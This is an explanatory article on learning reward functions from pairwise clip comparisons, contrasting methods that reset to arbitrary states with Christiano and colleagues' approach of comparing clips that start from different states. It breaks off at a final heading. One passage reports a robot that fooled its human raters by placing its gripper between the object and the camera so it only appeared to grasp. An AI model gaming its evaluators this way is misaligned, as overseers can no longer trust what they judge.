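# Learning reward functions from pairwise trajectory comparisons without system resets

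## What does it mean to learn a reward from comparisons, and what is a reset?

Preference-based reinforcement learning teaches a computer system a task by showing a person two recordings of its behaviour at a time and asking which is better. After many such choices, a program fits a numerical score that accounts for them, and the system trains to earn a high score. The method is useful where nobody can write the goal down as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. It is easy to see whether the egg came out well, but hard to write a function of the robot's sensor readings that measures this.

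The two recordings may begin in the same situation or in different ones. Starting them in the same situation requires a reset, which means putting the system into a chosen state and letting it run from there. This is easy in software but hard in a real kitchen. Later work on learning from comparisons dropped the early assumption that the system could be reset.

### States, rewards and value

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a loop. At each step the system, or agent, is in some state and takes an action, then receives a number, the reward, and moves to a new state. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions, possibly with some randomness. The sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and a clip is a short piece of a trajectory shown to a person (also called a segment or fragment). In Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the state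 must include everything about the past that affects the future. This condition makes a reset useful, because two runs that begin in the same state have the same prospects under the same policy, whatever happened before.

The return is the sum of the rewards from some point to the end of the run. For tasks with no natural end, researchers usually multiply a reward that lies t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1, so that the sum stays finite. The value of a state s under a policy π is the return to expect when the agent starts in s and follows π:

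V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, follow π ]

The best achievable value, written V*(s), is the value under an optimal policy.

A corridor of eleven squares, numbered 0 to 10, is enough to see these quantities at work. The agent moves one square left or right at each step, and a move left from square 0 leaves it where it is. Every step brings a reward of −1, the run ends at square 10, and there is no discounting. The corridor is a straightened version of a maze in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, where a reward of −1 per step encourages a robot to escape as fast as it can. From square x the shortest way out takes 10 − x steps, so

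V*(x) = −(10 − x),

which is −3 from square 7 and −8 from square 2. An agent that tosses a fair coin before every move needs 54 steps on average to get out from square 7, so under that policy the same square has a value of −54. The reward for a step is −1 wherever the agent stands. All the difference between squares lies in where they lead.

### From demonstrations to comparisons

The corridor's reward takes one line to write, but a reward for driving is harder to specify. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) lists what a driver trades off: a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. A reward function would need an exact weight for each, and although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they did not believe they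 could supply the weights. It is more natural to show a learner how to drive. Learning a task from an expert's demonstrations is called apprenticeship learning. One form of it, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour.

Their algorithm assumes that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, R(s) = w·φ(s), such as whether there was a recent collision or whether the car is in the middle lane. The value of a policy π is then w·μ(π), where μ(π) lists the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy. The algorithm starts with a random policy. At each step, it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then trains the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops when the margin falls below a small tolerance. At that point, some mixture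 of the collected policies nearly matches the expert's feature totals. Because these totals determine a policy's value for any given weights, the mixture does nearly as well as the expert under the true weights, whatever they are.

The weights that the algorithm finds along the way may be quite wrong, and Abbeel and Ng do not claim that they are correct. Different rewards can favour the same behaviour. For example, potential shaping gives every state a number called its potential, and adds to each step's reward the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. This leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

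A more practical obstacle is that apprenticeship learning needs somebody who can do the task. People cannot easily demonstrate movements for a machine with many joints and a body very unlike their own. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, observe that an expert who cannot easily give a demonstration may still recognise the desired behaviour, or tell which of two attempts comes closer to it. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare such a person to a sports coach, whose feedback helps an athlete although the coach typically cannot perform at the athlete's level. With this kind of feedback, the learner may also outperform any demonstration its teacher could have given.

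A comparison takes less effort from a person than a demonstration, but it also gives the learner less information. A demonstration supplies an action for every state it visits, while a choice between two clips carries at most one bit. It therefore matters a lot which pairs, called queries, the person sees. The two kinds of evidence are still somewhat related. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) treat an expert's actions as evidence of what the expert prefers.

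### From choices to numbers

A person's answers are choices, and reinforcement learning needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to estimate the strength of sports teams from the results of their matches. If clip A has score R_A and clip B has score R_B, the probability that the person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B))].

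The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Christiano and colleagues score a clip by its partial return, which is the sum of only the rewards inside the clip. They compare these scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose an agent makes two complete runs through the corridor, both from square 7. In run A it walks straight out in three steps, for a return of −3. In run B it first steps left to square 6 and then walks right to the exit, taking five steps for a return of −5. The difference is 2, so the model predicts that a person picks A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. If the reward per step had been −0.5 instead of −1, the difference would have been 1 and the probability about 0.73. The scale of the rewards therefore represents how reliably the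 person tells the better run from the worse one. Adding the same amount to both returns doesn't change the prediction, because the formula uses only their difference.

Learning reverses this calculation by inferring the rewards from known choices. The learner starts with a reward model, a function (now nearly always a neural network) that assigns a number to each state and action, and adjusts it until its predictions fit the recorded choices. The standard penalty for each query is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. In the example above, the penalty would be 0.13 if the person picked A and 2.13 if they picked B. If they picked B, training would push the two scores closer together or reverse their order.

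The formula can be applied to any two clips A and B that have scores, even if they begin in different states. It is harder to tell whether a person's choice between them reflects those scores, as the formula assumes, and this depends a good deal on where the clips begin.

### Four degrees of reset

Researchers assume different amounts of control over where the agent starts. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) describes several forms of access to an environment, three of which matter here. Work on robots adds a fourth, in which the agent never starts over.

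An arbitrary reset lets the researcher put the system into any state and run it from there. This is possible with a simulator, a program that takes any state and action and returns a next state. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call such a program a generative model, which here has nothing to do with generating text. In a physics simulator, the position and speed of every joint and object are numbers in memory that a programmer can overwrite. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes OmniReset, which uses such resets on a large scale. It starts a simulated robot from a wide range of arrangements of robot and object, because training that keeps revisiting a narrow region of states soon stops improving.

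A weaker ability is to return only to states that the agent has already visited, just as a player with saved games can reload any room they have reached but no others. *Go-Explore* (2019) presents an algorithm for games with rare rewards that saves the emulator's state at promising points and later restores it to explore further. In *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) call this kind of access a local simulator. They credit it with Go-Explore's large lead over agents trained on ordinary episodes in Montezuma's Revenge, a notoriously difficult Atari game.

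A system can also return to an earlier state through its own actions, as in a later version of the algorithm in *First return, then explore* (2020), but this takes steps, so it isn't a reset in the sense meant here. The distinction is less sharp when nothing is random. For example, an agent that always starts on square 0 of the corridor can get back to square 7 by repeating seven moves to the right.

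An episodic reset returns the system only to its usual starting state, or to a random draw from its usual starting states. In reinforcement learning, the environment usually resets this way after each episode, and the agent tries again. With a physical robot, somebody has to put the robot and the objects back in their starting positions. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot learning to close a door, where a person must reopen the door after every success. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) counts the robot time, wear and human attention that each practice attempt involves. Part of a reset can be automated. In *CRONOS* (2026), a study of robot manipulation with few resets, software returned the arm to its starting pose and left the rest of the scene as it was. That partial reset alone raised one model's success rate by 25 percentage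 points at the shorter of two intervals between full scene resets, and by 10 points at the longer.

At the far end, the agent is never reset. The environment draws a starting state once, and the agent continues from wherever its earlier actions have left it. A cleaning robot that learns in someone's home is in this position, because if it pushes an object out of reach, the object stays there. *You Only Live Once* (2022) studies a version with a single long trial that ends when the agent completes the task, with no human help along the way.

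Sharma and colleagues use one number, ε, to describe the range from episodic resets to a single life with no resets. At each step, the environment is reset to a starting state with probability ε and otherwise follows its own dynamics, so a reset comes every 1/ε steps on average. Standard practice is a reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, which corresponds to an ε between 0.01 and 0.001. If a person resets a robot only every few hours or days, ε falls to between 0.00001 and 0.000001, and in a single life it is zero. The algorithms that Sharma and colleagues tested did worse as resets became rarer, including some designed for rare resets.

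In robotics, "reset-free" usually means that the robot learns without episodic resets. In the literature on learning from comparisons, "without resets" usually means only without arbitrary resets, and many such methods still restart their episodes. Christiano and colleagues, for example, tested their method on simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo and on Atari games. Sharma and colleagues classify the MuJoCo tasks as explicitly episodic and the Atari games as implicitly episodic, because a game restarts when the player dies or finishes. Both environments are software, so a programmer could have loaded chosen states into them, but the method does not do this.

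The two approaches therefore differ in whether the clips being compared start from the same state. Wilson and colleagues assume a simulator that accepts any starting state, so they can show the expert two short trajectories from a common state, which is a same-start comparison. Christiano and colleagues do not assume that they can reset the system to an arbitrary state, so their clips generally begin in different states, and each query is a different-start comparison. They acknowledge that this "complicates the interpretation of human comparisons", and the corridor example shows why. If both clips begin on square 7, any difference between them comes from the agent's actions. If one begins on square 7 and the other on square 2, the first agent starts five steps nearer the exit, so a person who prefers the first clip may be judging the agent's behavior or only its starting position.

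## How does learning work when both trajectories start from the same state?

When both trajectories start from the same state, only the agent's actions and chance can make them differ, which removes the doubt raised by the corridor. Chess annotators make this kind of comparison when they grade a move against the alternatives in the same position, and they use separate symbols to show which side stands better. In *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) point out that the two grades can differ, since an excellent move may be a player's only escape from immediate defeat and still lead to a poor position.

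### Comparing single actions

Fürnkranz and colleagues define preferences over trajectories that "typically though not necessarily" begin in the same state, but their algorithm always compares actions taken from the same state. Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues presented an earlier version in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), which proposed replacing the numerical evaluation of each action with comparisons between pairs of actions.

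For each state in a sample, the algorithm simulates taking every available action and then following its current policy until the run ends or reaches a step limit. These simulated runs are called rollouts. Because the environment is partly random, the algorithm repeats the rollouts and checks whether one action did significantly better than another. Each clear difference becomes a training example of the form "in state s, action a is better than action b". The algorithm learns from these examples to rank the actions in any state. The new policy chooses the top-ranked action in each state, and the process repeats.

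Comparing pairs of actions makes better use of the rollouts than searching for the single best action. The older algorithm that Cheng and colleagues built on learns from a state only if one action is significantly better than all the others. Fürnkranz and colleagues measured the difference on a task where a cart must balance an upright pole. With nine possible pushes, only 27% of the sampled states had such an action, while 78% gave at least one usable pair.

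All of this requires resetting the system to arbitrary states. To compare nine actions with 200 rollouts each, the largest number in these experiments, the program has to return to the same state 1,800 times. To get sample states for the cart, Fürnkranz and colleagues took up to 100 random actions from the upright position and used the resulting state. For Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car with a weak engine must rock its way out of a valley, they drew positions and speeds uniformly at random, whether or not any policy would have brought the car there.

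A program, rather than a person, made all the comparisons. In the balancing and driving tasks, it compared the rewards that the rollouts had collected. In a simulation of cancer treatment, it used a fixed rule that ranked survival above death. If the patient survived both treatments, one was better only if it was at least as good on both peak toxicity and final tumour size. If each treatment was better on one measure, the program left the pair unranked. With this rule, Fürnkranz and colleagues did not have to assign a number to a patient's death, whereas an earlier study of the same simulation had set it at −60.

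### Comparing whole behaviours

In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) wanted to train swarms of small robots but had no simulator they could trust. The computation needed to simulate a swarm grows faster than the number of robots, and small manufacturing differences between the robots make the simulation inaccurate. They therefore had the robot carry out an entire behaviour while an expert ranked it against earlier ones. A program groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes each behaviour by the share of time spent in each cluster. It then weights the clusters so that the behaviours the expert ranked higher get higher totals. Between demonstrations the robot tries new policies by itself, and the expert sees the one with the best combination of predicted score and novelty.

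This procedure needs no arbitrary reset, since someone only has to launch the robot again. Akrour and colleagues treat variation in where it starts as noise, and suggest discarding the first stretch of each run to reduce it. In a maze, the robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, against 140 when the expert's rankings guided the search directly. The expert's time was the only thing saved, however. With the settings for the maze, the robot tried 70 policies unseen for each one it demonstrated. (For the sake of reproducibility, the tests themselves ran in a simulator, with a program in the expert's place.)

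*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), published a year later by the same researchers, improved the choice of what to demonstrate. The expert only says whether each new behaviour improves on the best so far. The program considers all the weightings consistent with the expert's answers so far. For each weighting, it takes the higher of the candidate behaviour's score and the current best's score, and it favours the candidate with the highest average of these values. A candidate that would probably lose can therefore still be worth showing if it would be a great improvement under some of the weightings. Computing the exact average takes too much computation, so the program approximates it.

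In each test, every run began in the same state. In Mountain Car, the car stood still in the valley, and the simulated cancer patient had a tumour of size 1.3 and no toxicity. An episodic reset was therefore enough to produce pairs of trajectories with the same start. After 15 demonstrations, the learner performed as well as inverse reinforcement learning, which had received an expert's trajectory at the outset. However, the expert has to watch whole runs, up to 1,000 steps each in Mountain Car, and can compare behaviour only from the usual starting point.

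### A short query and a hidden target

Wilson and colleagues objected to the length of such demonstrations. In their view, the queries of the 2011 method require an expert to know how well complete policies perform, and each trajectory must be long enough to show how the policy divides its time among states. They preferred short snippets, which are easier to judge. A snippet can show how a policy handles a situation only if it starts in that situation, so their method needs arbitrary resets.

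To make a query, the learner picks a state s and runs two policies from it for K steps each, where K is usually far smaller than the length of a full episode. The expert says which of the two trajectories is closer to the desired behaviour. Wilson and colleagues model this answer with a target policy instead of a reward function. They assume the expert tends to prefer the trajectory that more closely resembles what the target policy would have done from s. The learner has to infer this policy from the expert's answers.

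All candidate policies in the experiments have the same form. A policy computes a list of features φ(s) of the current state and picks action a with probability

π(a | s, θ) = exp(φ(s)·θ_a) / Σ_b exp(φ(s)·θ_b),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The numbers θ distinguish one policy from another, so the learner's task is to find the θ of the target policy.

Resemblance needs a measure. For two trajectories ξ and ξ′ of the same length, Wilson and colleagues go through the steps in parallel and add up the differences in states and actions:

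f(ξ, ξ′) = Σ_t ( ‖s_t − s′_t‖ + ‖a_t − a′_t‖ ).

A policy may act at random, so they define the distance between a trajectory ξ and a policy θ as an average,

d(ξ, θ) = E[ f(ξ, ξ*) ],

where ξ* is a trajectory that policy θ produces from the first state of ξ. The simple form of f takes every difference at face value, so a change of units, say from metres to centimetres, would change which differences dominate. Wilson and colleagues note that more sophisticated measures would fit into the same model.

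The last part of the model allows for mistakes. If θ is the target policy, the probability that the expert prefers ξ₁ to ξ₂ is

P(ξ₁ preferred to ξ₂ | θ) = Φ( [d(ξ₂, θ) − d(ξ₁, θ)] / σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. This is the probit model. Its curve has nearly the same S shape as the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model, and σ sets how often the expert errs on close pairs. Wilson and colleagues used σ = 1.

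The corridor example shows how much this differs from judging by reward. Suppose the target policy always moves right and two three-step runs both start on square 5. The target policy would visit squares 6, 7 and 8. In run A, the agent moves right, right and left, visiting squares 6, 7 and 6. In run B, it moves left, right and right, visiting squares 4, 5 and 6. If a move right counts as +1 and a move left as −1, each wrong move adds 2 to the distance. Run A has one wrong move and ends two squares off, so its distance is 2 + 2 = 4. Run B also has one wrong move, but because it comes first, the agent is two squares off after each of the three steps, so the distance is 2 + 6 = 8.

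Both runs take three steps and finish on square 6, so they have the same return and leave the agent with the same prospects. An expert who judged by reward would have no reason to prefer one over the other. Under the model of Wilson and colleagues, however, the expert picks run A with probability above 0.9999, because the difference of 4 is large compared with σ.

The method therefore learns a policy and uses closeness to that policy in place of a reward. A trajectory gets no credit for outperforming this target policy and can even lose a comparison by doing so. For example, if the target policy began with a needless step to the left, a run straight to the exit would count as a departure from it.

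### Inferring the policy

The learner combines the answers with Bayes' rule. Before any query it assumes a normal distribution over each number in θ, with mean 0 and variance 2, so that extreme values start out unlikely. After a set D of answered queries, the posterior, meaning the updated probability of each candidate, is

P(θ | D) ∝ P(θ) × Π P(answer | query, θ),

with one factor for every query in D. A candidate gains weight when the expert's choices were the likely ones under the assumption that this candidate was the target.

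No simple formula describes the resulting distribution, so Wilson and colleagues draw samples from it with Hybrid Monte Carlo, now better known as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. A candidate θ is like a ball on a landscape where well-supported policies lie in the valleys. The sampler gives the ball a random push, follows its path for a while using the slope of the ground, and then either keeps or rejects the point it has reached. Over many rounds, the ball visits well-supported policies more often than poorly supported ones.

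To find the slope, the program estimates how each distance d(ξ, θ) would change if θ changed slightly. It simulates trajectories of the candidate policy from the query's first state and measures how far each lies from the trajectory that the expert saw. It then weights these distances by how a small change in θ would affect the probability of the actions taken. The environment's transition probabilities don't depend on θ, so the calculation doesn't need them, and the simulator can be a black box that returns sample runs. Wilson and colleagues sample many policies this way and select the one with the highest posterior probability.

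The inference step therefore uses arbitrary resets, although the expert doesn't see them. After 50 queries from 50 different states, the program must simulate each candidate policy from all 50 states to see how well it fits the expert's answers. It would still need these resets if the two trajectories in a query started from different states. The formula would still apply, because the distance d compares each trajectory with what the policy would do from that trajectory's own first state, but the program would have to simulate from two starting states per query.

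### Choosing where to start and what to show

Even if a simulator can start from any state, not every state is a sensible place to start a query. Many combinations of positions and speeds are impossible or of no interest, such as those of a bicycle that has already crashed. Wilson and colleagues therefore assume that somebody supplies a distribution over sensible starting states for queries, separate from the one used to start ordinary episodes. This distribution may draw on knowledge of the task, or it may be uniform between a lower and an upper limit for each variable.

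The first rule for choosing queries, Query by Disagreement, is designed to avoid pairs of trajectories that are too similar for the expert to judge. The program draws a starting state from this distribution and two policies from the current posterior. It simulates both policies from that state several times and computes the average distance between their trajectories. If the average exceeds a threshold, the program runs each policy once more and shows the expert the two results. Otherwise it draws a new state and new policies. If no combination exceeds the threshold after a set number of attempts, it uses the best one so far. With σ = 1, the threshold is about 1.64. At that distance, if one of the two policies were the target and neither acted at random, the expert would pick the right trajectory 95% of the time.

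The program uses resets to arbitrary states to generate the trajectories in each query, to find out beforehand where candidate policies disagree, and to check candidates against past answers. A robot that can return only to its usual starting pose could do these things only from that pose.

The other rule, Expected Belief Change, looks one answer ahead. The program generates a set of possible queries from random starting states and pairs of sampled policies. For each query it considers both possible answers and calculates how much each would alter the posterior:

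V = ∫ | P(θ | D) − P(θ | D and the new answer) | dθ.

Expected Belief Change averages the two values of V, weighted by the current probability of each answer, and shows the expert the query with the highest average. A query scores high when plausible policies predict different answers, and close to zero when they all agree on how likely each answer is, because the answer then wouldn't change the belief about the policies. To estimate V, the program has to simulate the sampled policies from the starting state of every possible query. Expected Belief Change took about ten times as long to compute as Query by Disagreement.

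### Four tests

Wilson and colleagues tested the method on four simulated control tasks. As a baseline, they made random queries by drawing two policies from the prior, ignoring earlier answers, and running both from a state drawn from the same distribution of starting states.

| Task | Goal | Numbers in θ | Steps per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | Swing a two-link robot into a handstand by applying torque at the hip | 12 | 10 |
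| Mountain Car | Drive an underpowered car out of a valley | 16 | 10 |
| Cart-Pole | Balance a pole on a cart and keep the cart in place | 12 | 10 or 20 |
| Bicycle | Keep a bicycle upright for 30,000 steps | 100 | 300 |

The learner found the target policy in all four tasks, even with random queries, but the number of queries it needed varied a great deal. In Mountain Car, it needed more than 500 random queries to match its performance after 50 queries chosen by Expected Belief Change. Choosing queries also helped considerably in Cart-Pole. In both tasks, large regions of the policy space produce almost identical behaviour, so two random policies often gave trajectories that were hard to tell apart, and later random queries tended to resemble earlier ones.

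In Acrobot, about 25 random queries were enough to identify the target, which left little to improve. In Bicycle, the chosen queries were hardly better than random ones, in large part because of the starting states. From most configurations the bicycle goes into a spiral that no policy can correct, so good and bad policies look alike. Wilson and colleagues therefore started their queries only from states close to balance. From there, poor policies soon become easy to recognize, especially over 300 steps, and good policies are common enough that random pairs often include one. This choice of starting states made random queries informative, providing much of the benefit that a selection rule would otherwise provide. Being able to start anywhere was useful here because the experimenters knew which states to choose.

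Expected Belief Change did slightly better than Query by Disagreement in every task except Bicycle. This overall pattern is more certain than the details of the experiments, because the paper contradicts itself on two of them. The text gives 10 steps per trajectory for Cart-Pole and averages over 20 runs, while the caption of the results figure gives 20 steps and 50 runs. The number of steps matters more to anyone repeating the Cart-Pole test, since a longer trajectory gives the expert more to judge, while the number of runs affects only how precise the curves are.

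The Mountain Car results can be roughly compared with those in *APRIL*, which used whole runs. With fifty queries of two 10-step trajectories each, the expert watches 1,000 steps. *APRIL* used 15 demonstrations of up to 1,000 steps each, although successful runs ended sooner. The policies and standards of success differed, so this comparison doesn't establish that one method is better. It does suggest that short snippets can reduce how much the expert has to watch, but they require a simulator that can start them in states where they are informative.

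These studies do not show whether real experts would answer as the model assumes, because all their experts were programs. In the tests by Wilson and colleagues, the program had a hand-designed target policy, computed the same distances as the learner, and chose at random with probabilities given by the probit formula. The learner's model of how the expert made decisions was therefore correct, which is the most favourable case for Bayesian inference. A person might care more about a single dangerous moment than about the sum of small deviations, or might not have a definite target policy in mind. The random baseline also started both trajectories in the same state, so the experiments measure the benefit of choosing queries well when resets are available, but not how much the shared start contributed.

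## How does learning work when the clips start from different states?

Like Wilson and colleagues, Christiano and colleagues used short clips, but they did not require the clips to start from the same state. They took the clips from the agent's behavior during training, so nobody had to choose where a clip begins.

### Why not choose the starting state?

Wilson and colleagues assumed that a distribution of sensible starting states was available. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues give two reasons why this assumption fails on larger tasks.

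First, random states may be unreachable. Mountain Car has two state variables, position and speed, and the car could reach almost any combination of them. The larger robots in the 2017 experiments have dozens of degrees of freedom. Setting every joint angle and speed at random would often produce a pose that the robot could not reach through any movement.

The second reason is that good behaviour occupies only a small part of the state space. In a steady walk the joints move together, so a few numbers, such as the point in the stride and the speed, describe nearly every state the walker passes through. A random pose would almost certainly be far from these states, and a comparison that began there would be about recovering from an odd position rather than walking. Wilson and colleagues had already faced a mild form of this problem with the bicycle, which they started only from states close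 to balance.

Both reasons apply only to resets that use random states. A program could save the simulator's state in the middle of a run, as Go-Explore does, and start two clips from that point. The saved state would be reachable because the agent had already reached it, and once the agent had some skill, the state would also be close to those a good policy visits.

### One scale for all situations

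The method uses a single reward model to score every step of every clip, which replaces the need for a common starting state. The model's inputs are the agent's action and its observation, which is whatever the agent receives from the environment and may be less than the full state. For Atari games, the input is the last four frames, because a single frame doesn't show which way things are moving.

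Christiano and colleagues define what it would mean for this to work perfectly. A person's preferences are generated by a reward function r if the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 whenever

Σ r(o¹_t, a¹_t) > Σ r(o²_t, a²_t),

where each sum runs over the steps of one clip. The condition holds for any two clips of the same length, wherever they begin. If one clip shows a robot struggling on its back and the other shows a robot in full stride, their two sums still have to be comparable. When both clips start from the same state, the learner needs only to rank what can happen from that state.

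Clips from very different states can get comparable scores through comparisons with clips in between, just as two chess players who have never met can have comparable ratings through a chain of shared opponents. The neural network also helps because it tends to give similar observations similar scores. Comparisons still leave some features of the reward undetermined. For example, adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the difference in total reward between two equally long clips.

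### The training loop

Three processes run at the same time and feed one another.

The agent acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more predicted reward. The reward model keeps changing as answers come in, so Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods, which cope relatively well with such changes. These methods make actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. Before the algorithm receives the predicted rewards, the program shifts them to an average of zero and rescales them to a fixed standard deviation, which is 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari.

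The second process cuts clips from the recorded behaviour and sends pairs to a person. Clips last 1.5 seconds in the robot tasks (15 to 60 steps, depending on the robot) and about 1.7 seconds (25 steps) in Atari. The program prioritises pairs on which its current predictions disagree. The person can choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip. The program discards "can't tell" pairs, so the reward model learns nothing from the situations that people find hardest to compare.

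The third process fits the reward model to the answers by minimising the cross-entropy, which is the sum over all queries of the logarithmic penalty from the corridor example. The penalty for a tie is the average of the penalties for the two possible choices, and it is lowest when the two clips have equal scores.

Christiano and colleagues extend this basic scheme by training an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers, drawn with replacement. The agent's reward is the average of the three models' normalised outputs. They also hold back 1/e of the answers, about 37%, to check each model on data it hasn't seen. If a model does much worse on these answers than on its training data, the program penalises large network weights more heavily.

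Another addition allows for careless answers. The plain Bradley-Terry model treats mistakes as vanishingly rare when one clip is far better than the other, but people slip at a fairly constant rate however easy the question. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which changes the predicted probability P to

P′ = 0.9 P + 0.05.

If two clips differ in score by 10 and the person picks the lower one, the plain model gives that choice a probability of about 0.00005 and a penalty of 10. With the allowance, the probability can't fall below 0.05, so the penalty can't exceed about 3. This limits how far a single odd answer can distort the reward, including when the person was swayed by where a clip began.

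Queries continue throughout training, but at a falling rate. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons come from an untrained policy, as do the first 500 in Atari. Later comparisons come from an increasingly capable agent, which reaches by itself the kind of starting states that Wilson and colleagues had to specify by hand. Because the clips change as the agent improves, the Atari reward model trains only on the latest 3,000 answers.

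### What the raters had to judge

Most of the raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. Their written instructions, which Christiano and colleagues include in an appendix, were to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only events they could see in it.

The Atari instructions covered clips that start from different states. After playing the game for five minutes, raters were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, such as whether it had more lives left or had reached a more advanced level. They were to treat a clip as average play if the agent was already dead at the start, but as definitely bad if the agent died during the clip. A rater who follows these rules judges clips roughly by their partial return.

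For several robot tasks, the guide instead made the robot's position part of the judgement. The four-legged Ant should above all be upright, the pendulum should point up, and the arm in the Reacher task should be close to a red dot. A clip can therefore win because of where it starts. An Ant that starts the clip standing beats one that has fallen over, even if it then does nothing. This is consistent with the model, because in these tasks a good position earns reward at every step.

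### Results

In the main experiments, Christiano and colleagues hid the true reward from the agent and used it only to measure performance afterwards. They compared learning from human raters with learning from a synthetic rater, a program that always picks the clip with more true reward, and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated robot tasks, with 700 human comparisons for each. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in every task. Human comparisons ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, depending on the task. But on Ant, human comparisons worked clearly better, apparently because the instruction to prefer upright robots gave the agent useful guidance early on. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, agents on average did slightly better than those trained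 on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest this was because the learned reward also gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before success.

Results were less even on the seven Atari games, which used 5,500 human comparisons each. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match or approach ordinary training. Agents trained on synthetic labels came close more slowly in Seaquest and Qbert, and in Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a good deal but never caught up. Training on human labels often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer synthetic labels. In Enduro, a racing game, it worked better than training on the score. An agent that drives at random rarely passes another car, so it can learn little from the score, whereas people rewarded any progress towards passing.

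Qbert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours, was the clear failure. With human labels, the agent never learned to complete the first level. Synthetic labels eventually worked, so neither the reward model nor the learning algorithm was the obstacle. Christiano and colleagues suspect short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to judge.

The researchers also taught behaviours for which no reward function existed, answering the queries themselves. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to do backflips, land upright and repeat, after 900 queries in less than an hour. In that time the robot gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017). A 1.5-second clip could begin on the ground or in mid-air, so a researcher might have to compare the take-off of one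 flip with the landing of another. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip. A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 queries, and a car in Enduro learned to stay level with the traffic from about 1,300.

Contractors answered a typical query in three to five seconds, so an experiment with human raters took 30 minutes to five hours of their time. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, who had shown raters whole trajectories, but used less than ten times as much human time.

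A person who sees only a short video can also be fooled. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

### Clips collected too early and clips too short

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and retrained the agents with synthetic labels. Two of these tests are relevant to the choice of starting states.

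In one experiment, raters made all their comparisons at the beginning of training. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, because the agent later reached situations that the early clips had not covered. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. With arbitrary resets, a researcher could have shown raters these later situations from the beginning. Without them, the researcher has to keep collecting comparisons as the agent improves.

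The other test, run only on the robot tasks, used clips of a single step. Such a clip shows little besides its starting state, so each comparison is almost entirely between starting states. The results were much worse for the same number of comparisons, and matching the full method would have taken significantly more comparisons.

Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. Christiano and colleagues noticed that raters needed a while to understand the situation in a short clip, and that beyond a certain length, the time per answer grew in proportion to the length of the clip. They aimed for the shortest clips for which the time was proportional. When the clips start in different states, the rater has to understand two situations per answer instead of one, though nobody measured the effect.

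### Did the method overcome the problem of unlike starts?

Christiano and colleagues say that their algorithm "overcomes" the difficulty of learning from comparisons between clips that start from different states, even when the raters don't understand the algorithm. The results support a modest version of this claim, since agents learned most of the tasks from such raters' comparisons.

The experiments with synthetic raters don't show whether different starting states mislead human raters. Synthetic raters compare sums of true reward, exactly as the reward model assumes, so different starting states can't mislead them. The only evidence comes from the human experiments, which consist of one run per task. In two of the robot tasks, Reacher and Half-Cheetah, the rater was one of the researchers.

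None of the ablations compared same-start with different-start queries, although the simulated environments would have allowed it. The gap between human and synthetic labels doesn't isolate the effect of different starts either. Christiano and colleagues attribute the gap in Atari to labelling errors, disagreement between contractors and uneven labelling rates, but confusion over starting positions could also have contributed. On some tasks, such as Ant, people gave helpful guidance that the true reward lacked, which could hide a loss from different starts. The written guide probably helped too, since it told raters what to do when one agent was in a better position than the other. The experiments therefore show that people can teach these tasks without a common start, but they don't measure how many fewer comparisons people would have needed to label with one.

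### Restarts that the agent cannot see

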